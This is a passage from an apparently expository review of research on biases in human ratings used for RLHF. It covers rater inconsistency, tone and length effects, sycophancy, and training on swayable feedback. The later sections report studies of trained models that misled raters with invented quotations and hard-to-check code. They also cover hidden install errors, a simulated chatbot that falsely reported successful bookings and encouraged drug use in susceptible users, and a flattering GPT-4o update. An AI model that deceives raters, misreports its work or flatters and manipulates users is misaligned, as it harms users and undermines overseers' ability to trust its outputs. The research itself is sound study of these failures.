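If raters hold many preferences weakly, their ratings should vary when they judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, also out of 100. The paper measures inconsistency in three ways, some more convincing than others.

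The first method was to find pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person and count a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent. In an appendix check at the same level of similarity, 55 per cent of 43,933 pairs were. The true rate is hard to judge, partly because these figures differ so much and partly because some of the pairs contained different answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer, and a rater may have good reasons to score two answers to one question differently.

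The researchers examined 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model all matched. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, including every greeting and other routine exchange, reasoning that nobody has a stable preference about such things. That is reasonable, but their finding that routine content produces non-attitudes then follows partly from how they sorted the cases. The raters were also giving scores rather than choosing between answers, and someone who scores more generously on some days than others can still choose the same answer each time.

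For PluriHarms they used pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. This comes closer to a survey wording experiment, although there were only three such pairs. About 71 per cent of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. The averages show whether people moved in the same direction:

| Subject of the two requests | Scores more than 30 points apart | Change in average score |
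|---|---|---|
| Executives at a bank | 5% | 0.0 |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 22% | 1.1 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 24% | 14.9 |

Individuals were almost as inconsistent about the software as about the reactor, but their inconsistencies about the software cancelled out. Only the reactor wording produced a shared bias, and collecting more labels would not remove it. The researchers judged the two reactor requests equivalent, but some people may have thought one described a more dangerous act.

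The third measure compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they vary overall:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much the person's scores varied. But nobody scored the same item twice for this measure, and requests on one theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Someone who carefully separates a worried question about self-harm from a dangerous one may therefore look less consistent than someone who gives every request about self-harm a score near 100.

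The finding that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6 per cent of harm verdicts depends on this ratio. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6 per cent figure appears to combine both counts, because 17 changes among the 150 requests in PluriHarms would be about 11 per cent. Removing half the raters at random would also change some close verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

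The more consistent raters also scored requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient. The pattern could also arise because people who call most requests harmful make fewer distinctions within a theme, and so appear more consistent.

Age, politics, personality and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, just as it is difficult to identify resistant respondents in surveys. The researchers think raters may judge clear differences in quality consistently, and they concede that many RLHF tasks involve such differences. The evidence does not contradict this view, because it concerns routine exchanges and disputed judgements about harm.

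### Which survey effects carry over

| Effect known from surveys or related experiments | Result in labelling | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and order of questions change answers | Reproduced; up to about 7 points | Kern and colleagues |
| People avoid answers that bring extra work | Reproduced, but weak; no loss of accuracy | Beck and colleagues |
| People answer the same question differently on different occasions | Reproduced; rate uncertain | Ghafouri and colleagues |
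| Rewording a question changes answers | Mixed; one intended effect in small samples | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues |
| Early options have an advantage | No sign of it with two answers | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
| First impressions colour later judgements | Did not appear | Beck and colleagues |
| Payment for accuracy reduces errors | Did not appear with a small bonus | Beck and colleagues |

People may also change their labels because they know how the labels will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people adjusted their choices when they believed those choices would train an AI. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the AI better behaviour. This differs from an ordinary demand effect, in which people try to please the researcher, because these people were trying to influence the system.

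These experiments leave several other survey effects untested. None measured acquiescence by giving one group a claim and another its opposite, changed the range of a rating scale, offered a "don't know" option to only some raters, or varied who appeared to be asking for the label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, for instance towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They set out a plan for testing this but have no data yet.

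The largest gap in the evidence is on preference labels. Only two studies (Wu; Dsouza and Kovatchev) had people choose between two chatbot answers, and neither changed the wording of the question to see whether a different answer would win.

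## Which features of an answer win ratings without making it better?

The labelling experiments did not change the answers. It is hard to change one feature of an answer without also changing its content, because a longer or more confident answer usually makes different claims. Many studies therefore use answers that a model has rewritten, or votes on answers that happened to differ in that feature.

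### Assertiveness

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes mistakes harder to notice. They asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some requests included an instruction, hidden from raters, to answer authoritatively, as if the model knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if it did not. Workers from Prolific marked each answer for factual errors, with instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a sample of the answers more carefully to estimate how many really contained errors.

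| Tone of the answer | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every mark the workers made was right, they caught more than half of the faulty answers written in a cautious tone, about a fifth of those written without an instruction, and fewer than a tenth of those written in an assertive tone.

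The researchers' own figures are rough because they checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so 24.6 and 20.3 per cent amount to about 14 and 12 faulty answers. The instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers were shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and models told to be cautious refused about a quarter of requests, which the table leaves out. Some errors in cautious answers may also have been easier to spot. Even so, workers reported the fewest errors in the tone where the researchers found the most, and a difference in content would not easily produce that.

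Complex language had no comparable effect. Workers found errors in 5.1 per cent of answers written in simple words and 4.4 per cent of those full of technical terms, while the researchers found errors in 25.0 per cent of the simple answers and 18.6 per cent of the technical ones.

Other workers scored the same answers for overall quality from 1 to 5. Their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed, although good answers may also sound more assertive. In an earlier round of the study, refusals lowered the quality score most, and factual errors much less.

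In that round, Hosking and colleagues also showed workers some unaltered answers under the wrong request. An answer about gin is no less accurate under a question about bicycles, but workers marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then assumed that it contained errors. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it would also help an answer that makes a good first impression.

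### Admitting doubt and explaining at length

If raters trust a confident tone, they should trust an answer less when it expresses doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in it and agreed with it less often. They also gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

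In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident that an AI's answer was right, even when the extra text did not make the answer more accurate.

Neither experiment asked people to choose between two answers. But if raters prefer the answer they think is more likely to be right, omitting expressions of doubt and adding a paragraph of explanation could win votes for a wrong answer.

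### Length, formatting and emoji

The largest body of evidence on length comes from Arena, whose visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving one score to each model instead of one to each answer. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, added terms for style:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

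Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ is the weight voters give that feature. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. Twenty extra tokens (words or parts of words) therefore count for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the ratio is 0.02, than between answers of 20 and 40, where it is 0.33.

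The site estimates these weights and the models' scores together from the votes. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer, the weight on length accounts for some of those wins and the model's score falls. In the first results, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the analysis. Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. Between equally strong models, one more unit of length on the site's scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 56 per cent. Headings had a weight of 0.029, lists 0.020 and bold text 0.014, each worth less than one percentage point per unit. The weight for emoji was −0.004, so they made no noticeable difference to votes.

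In the raw votes, very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. But the regression, which also accounts for which model wrote each answer, gave a very cheerful tone a weight of only 0.029. Some of the raw advantage probably arose because stronger models wrote the cheerful answers. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, perhaps because some visitors ask chatbots to insult them.

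Adjusting for tone and emoji as well as formatting lowered the standing of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators describing the Llama entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on comparisons that users made during ordinary chats. When one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer one won 67 per cent of the time and the shorter one 20 per cent, and the rest were ties. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

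Scale AI's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suspects people take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but slower models may write better answers.

The same doubt applies to length. Nobody assigned long and short versions of an answer at random. An answer may be long because it covers more, so adjusting for style can remove credit for useful detail as well as padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for randomised trials. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only up to a point, after which repetition became a problem.

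The weights also change with the setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records in August 2025 that style had different effects when models answered by searching the web, so the site stopped adjusting that ranking for style by default. In May 2026 it reported two further biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Users favoured the answer on the left, which Dsouza and Kovatchev had not seen in their smaller study. Users also favoured models from the same company as the chatbot they had already been talking to.

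None of these weights measures how often voters choose inaccurate answers. In July 2026 Arena used AI search agents to check over two million claims from its contests. About 87 per cent of the claims in ordinary chats were true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate than others, so a high ranking from voters is little guarantee of accuracy. This weak relationship does not mean that voters ignored errors they could see, because a model can score perfectly on accuracy by saying nothing useful, and voters rightly mark it down.

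### Invented references and polished layout

References make an answer look researched, and few raters will look them up. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) tested the effect of references and layout by editing one answer in a pair, either adding invented references or making the layout richer, without changing the substance. Both changes swayed some human judges and some AI judges, so an AI judge is not a reliable check on raters who fall for these features.

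The size of such effects is hard to interpret without a control, because some raters would change their verdict on a second reading anyway.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) also compared human and AI judges. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The researchers then had judges score qualities such as accuracy separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This made the AI judges better at assessing accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations. The workers may not have noticed the errors. If they had noticed them but cared more about fluency, a separate accuracy score should have helped.

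### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to at the cost of accuracy. It became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too flattering, but researchers had already found signs of it in preference labels. Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They used a language model to describe how the answers in each pair differed, then looked for the features that best predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors.

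They also asked people to choose between replies to common misconceptions. People usually preferred a truthful correction, but some chose a convincingly written reply that agreed with the misconception. This happened more often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

Later experiments randomly assign people to an agreeing or a critical AI and also measure the effect on their judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. An earlier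 version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the chatbot's instructions, which were to treat the user's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and morally unacceptable.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on seven-point scales, when the AI took their side.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
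|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Agreement with the user raised quality ratings in every experiment. In the live chat, the gain was about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the published margin of error. Agreement changed people's view of the dispute more than their opinion of the reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those whose AI had agreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those whose AI had criticised them.

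Agreement and friendliness often occur together, so Cheng and colleagues varied them separately in their first experiment, giving some replies a warm, informal tone and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to quality ratings, which means participants were rewarding agreement rather than friendliness.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the same reply 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it. But a reply that agreed with them changed their view of the dispute about as much in either case.

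These experiments had no neutral reply because, when the researchers tried one, people often took it as approval. The higher ratings could therefore mean that people reward agreement, or that they punish an AI for telling them they behaved badly. The difference matters for predicting what training will favour, because if people only punish criticism, avoiding it will raise a model's ratings but heavier flattery will not.

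Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model: an ordinary version with no special instructions, one that put accuracy before agreement, one that was mildly sycophantic and one that was strongly sycophantic. On a test of whether models stick to true answers when a user argues back, the accurate version was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 per cent. The researchers then assigned 200 people to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and another 198 to get feedback from one of them on emails they had written.

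People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. This fits the idea that disagreeing with users lowers ratings but extra flattery doesn't raise them. However, the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated opinions about 72 per cent of the time on one test, so more flattery may have had little room to raise its ratings. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference smaller than half a standard deviation.

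The agreeable versions did little measurable harm in these tasks. People changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to, and their final emails were of similar quality. The accurate version made people more likely to lose confidence in their opinions. However, the accuracy scores came from separate tests. The participants discussed questions with no agreed answer, so they had no chance to prefer a false statement to a true one.

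The effects were clearer in political conversations. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Talking to an agreeing chatbot made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. They saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' participants called the agreeing AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, and those who thought their adviser more objective were swayed more by its agreement.

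Agreement does not always push people further towards the side they already favour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to an ordinary chatbot made people's choices less polarised, even though the chatbot tended to take the user's side. One possible reason is that even a sympathetic reply can mention points the user had missed.

### Do people notice the flattery?

People can recognise sycophancy when a question directs their attention to it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people's sycophancy ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations. That difference is several times larger than any effect of flattery on quality ratings described here.

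People seem to notice sycophancy less when they are trying to get something done. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), participants worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Many noticed that the chatbots behaved differently but attributed this to how they had phrased their questions. One participant thought the more sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions had not been open-ended.

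Participants in the same study gave the less sycophantic chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas, and said that they improved more and felt more engaged with it. A task with visible results may help people appreciate disagreement. But when the chatbot contradicted one participant's mistaken theory about why a model was failing, the participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable. A preference label from this person would have counted against the better answer.

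Evidence from everyday use supports this. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Examples include confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or writing a personal message for the user to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users approved of conversations with the potential for distortion more often than of others. These conversations were also more personal and emotional, so the analysis cannot show that users approved because of the harmful part.

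### A real preference or a mistaken inference?

Raters may be right to reward some of these features. Arena argues that nothing is wrong with rewarding style, because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job. Headings can help a reader find the relevant step, and a kind reply may be what an upset person needs. Whether a preference for these features counts as influence depends on what the developer asked raters to judge.

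A single vote does not show why the rater chose an answer. If the baker with the dense bread prefers the answer with nine headings, they may like headings, or they may believe that an answer with so many must be accurate. Researchers could test this by telling half the raters in advance which two of the nine causes are wrong. If the answer wins just as often among those raters, people like it despite its errors. If it wins less often, some of the raters who weren't told chose it because they overestimated its accuracy.

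Hosking and colleagues asked workers whether answers contained factual errors, so a taste for confident writing cannot explain why the workers marked fewer errors in assertive answers. Assertiveness is therefore the best-supported case of raters wrongly inferring accuracy from style, although the answers also varied in content. Arena votes do not provide the same kind of evidence about length, because voters say only which answer they prefer.

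Researchers can study sycophancy using tasks with a right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) asked people to find a hidden rule with help from an AI, and measured how confident they became and whether they found the rule. If an agreeable AI raises people's confidence without helping them find the rule, their confidence is misplaced, even if they enjoyed the conversation.

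Personal disputes rarely have a right answer, so the best available test of an answer's quality may be to ask people again later. *Who's in Charge?* gives limited evidence of how they would respond. Approval was lower than usual where users showed signs of having acted on the AI's advice or value judgements against their own interests, but users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversations highly.

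## What happens when a system is trained on ratings it can sway?

A rater who mistakes a confident wrong answer for a right one produces one bad preference label. Training on such labels can make answers of that kind more common. To find out whether it does, researchers have to train a model on ratings and then judge its answers by a standard other than those ratings.

### Three rewards that can come apart

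Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards, which are three ways of scoring the same answer:

- True quality is what the developer wants, such as a program that works. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit.
- The human rating is the verdict a rater gives in practice, usually within minutes.
- The trained proxy is the score that training uses, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. It normally comes from a reward model.

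The answer that gave the baker nine causes, two of them wrong, might do badly on the first, well on the second and best on the third.

Training raises the proxy reward directly, but it raises human ratings and true quality only as far as the proxy tracks them. If only the reward model has a flaw, people can usually see the problem. Wen and colleagues cite a system that was rewarded on an automatic measure of summary quality and ended up writing barely readable summaries. If raters share the flaw, their ratings rise with the proxy while true quality stays the same, and anyone who spot-checks the output sees an improvement. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", short for "unintended sophistry".

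### An experiment with known answers

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks where they could check true quality. In the first, a model read a long passage and a question about it from the QuALITY reading test, picked one of two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS collection, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

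The researchers trained small open models with three proxies for human ratings. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the collection. This proxy correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

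The raters were better qualified than many. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten university students with Python experience for the programming task. The researchers had screened out careless applicants, including people who agreed blindly with the model. Raters had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and they could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, and they did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

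| Task and proxy | Rise in share of answers that raters approved | Raters' errors, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

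Raters approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, and these are the paper's best-known figures. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise.

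Reduced effort by the raters does not explain it either. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programming raters made more errors on the trained model's work, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

The raters' explanations help show what training changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with more convincing made-up quotations and statistics. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read, so a rater with three minutes could not check much.

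The trained model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but the rater found the error because its layout was clearer.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the proxies. This suggests that the proxies, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the more convincing mistakes.

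### What was wrong with the setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reading model rarely had enough text to answer the question. The original code, which they had hoped to build on, kept only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged the shortened passage insufficient to settle the question in 86 to 88 per cent of the examples.

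The reward model received even less, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the passage, it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Because neither model could identify the right answer, the model being trained could only improve its score by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

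They then corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original setup.

They attribute the original reward hacking (raising the reward without doing what the developer wants) entirely to the missing text, but a further run suggests that the older model or its prompts contributed. In that run, they kept the new model and prompts but again withheld most of the text. Their test for reward hacking was whether accuracy fell while the reward rose. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The test would also fail to detect a model that becomes more persuasive while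 its accuracy stays flat.

The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not fix this setup.

Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts even if the leading ones can. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They described intentionality as a spectrum and stood by their claim that the experiment illustrates unintended deception.

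The reply is reasonable about raters, who often have to judge claims they cannot check. It is less convincing about the model, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally give it the text those answers depend on. The paper had also described its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline without mentioning either restriction.

### What survives the criticism

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The repaired model still got 28 per cent of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often raters would accept those answers. If they accepted 70 per cent, as they did after the original training with the general reward model, they would wrongly approve about 20 answers in every 100. The same calculation gives about 35 in 100 for the original trained model and 22 for the model before training. A model's mistakes can therefore become more convincing without misleading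 people more often, if the model also makes fewer of them.

The original human results are still informative about raters. Screened and motivated people accepted far more wrong answers from a model that had become better at arguing but no better at answering. The 24-point rise therefore measures how far raters can be swayed under those conditions, not how ordinary RLHF affects a model that can find the right answer.

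The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the proxy checked whether programs worked, although only on the two simplest tests. Rewarding programs for passing easy tests is an obvious way to produce programs that fail only on hard ones. However, the researchers wrote this proxy as a rule to resemble human judgement, so the result is indirect evidence about preference labels.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed products, through feedback from users rather than annotators. They object to treating Wen and colleagues' figures as a measure of how strongly the incentive operates when a company trains on annotators' labels in the usual way.

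### Raters who see only part of the work

The reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading task scored arguments without access to their source. People are in a similar position when a chatbot searches the web or runs software and they see only its report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF does in such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that raters know what they want and judge fairly consistently, but have to guess about anything they can't see. RLHF then rewards the system for how good its work looks to raters, given those guesses.

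One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The rater sees only a log. Suppose a failure with an error message is worth −5 to the rater, a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix, and doing nothing is worth 0. An empty log could mean either a hidden failure or no attempt. A rater who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure gives the empty log this value:

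0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2

That is better than the −5 for a visible failure, so training favours hiding errors. This would change only if the rater thought that more than five in six empty logs concealed a failure.

Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose a successful installation leaves the log empty and is worth 6. Adding a long report lowers this to 5, because the rater has to read it. A rater who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt values it at 3, and so prefers the long report even though it makes the outcome worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

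They call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Their main theorem says that when RLHF settles on a system that looks better to raters than the best possible system but is actually worse, at least one of the two must be present. The proof starts from a simple identity:

average rating − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Compared with the best possible system, the trained one has a higher average rating and a lower average true value, so the difference between rating and true value (rating minus true value) is larger. Raters must therefore overestimate the trained system more, underestimate it less, or both. Greater overestimation is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with a lower true value is called overjustification.

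The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a log determined entirely by what happened. It does not establish how large either problem will be. It requires no intention from the system, and it holds whatever raters believe about the parts they cannot see.

### Learning which users to sway

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a chatbot that users asked to book things such as flights. The booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and they tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned it. After training on this feedback, the chatbot sometimes told users that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip or acted as if it had not yet tried to book.

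This was one of four simulated situations, all with language models playing the users. In another, users discussed personal problems as they might with a therapist. Some wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. Within a few rounds of training on users' feedback, it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft.

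Real users would not all reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into a susceptible group that approved of harmful encouragement and a group that approved of sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving well with almost everyone else.

The chatbot could tell the groups apart because each conversation included some background about the user, which suggested that susceptible users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. It also learned to target susceptible users whose background did not describe them as gullible, so the result did not depend on that clue. Treating the two groups differently earned the most approval, because encouraging the few susceptible users did not reduce approval from the rest.

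Damage limited to a few users is hard to detect from averages. When 2 per cent of its training users were susceptible, the chatbot scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some situations, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from falsely claiming success to discouraging the trip, which the second model was less likely to catch.

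The experiment shows what training does if susceptible users exist and a chatbot can recognise them. The researchers chose the 2 per cent figure and instructed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the result is not evidence of how common such users are. Anthropic found that users approve more often of conversations in which Claude might distort their beliefs or actions, which suggests that some real feedback rewards harmful answers. Williams and colleagues also cited Wen and colleagues' human study to support their results, but that support is weaker now that Carroll, a member of Williams's team, has helped to expose flaws in the study.

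### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, a similar problem appeared in a product with real users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

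OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

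Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked fine. The company also compared the responses of a small number of users given the update with those of people using the existing model, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

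The user trial could not independently check the new reward signal, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people approve of flattery, a model that learns to flatter from their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts those ratings. In terms of the three rewards, OpenAI trained the model on one measure of the human rating and then tested it on another. The expert testers came closest to assessing true quality, but they could report only an impression.

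This case is evidence that user feedback can favour agreement strongly enough to matter in a real product. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the change, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account describes no experiment that separates their effects. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when trial results look good.

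### Why user feedback is easier to sway

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so training can teach it only what works on annotators in general. Users, however, reveal their opinions, moods and plans in conversation, so a model can learn which approach works on which kind of person. It can also learn this from annotators who hold the conversation themselves before rating it, as Anthropic's early annotators did.

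It also helps that annotators can be instructed to put accuracy first. A user who presses a thumbs-up button may mean that the answer was correct, that it arrived quickly or that it made them feel better. Users also have a stake in many of the conversations they rate.

Users do have one advantage over annotators, because they may later find out whether the advice worked. The baker can bake another loaf, and the traveller will learn at the airport that there is no booking. But a thumbs-up given straight after the answer can't reflect what users learn later. If developers asked again once users knew the result, user feedback could be more accurate than an annotator's on questions like these.

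### How training enlarges a preference for agreement

Raters do not have to favour agreement strongly for it to spread. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They start from the ideal result of the usual training method, in which each possible answer becomes more or less likely according to its reward:

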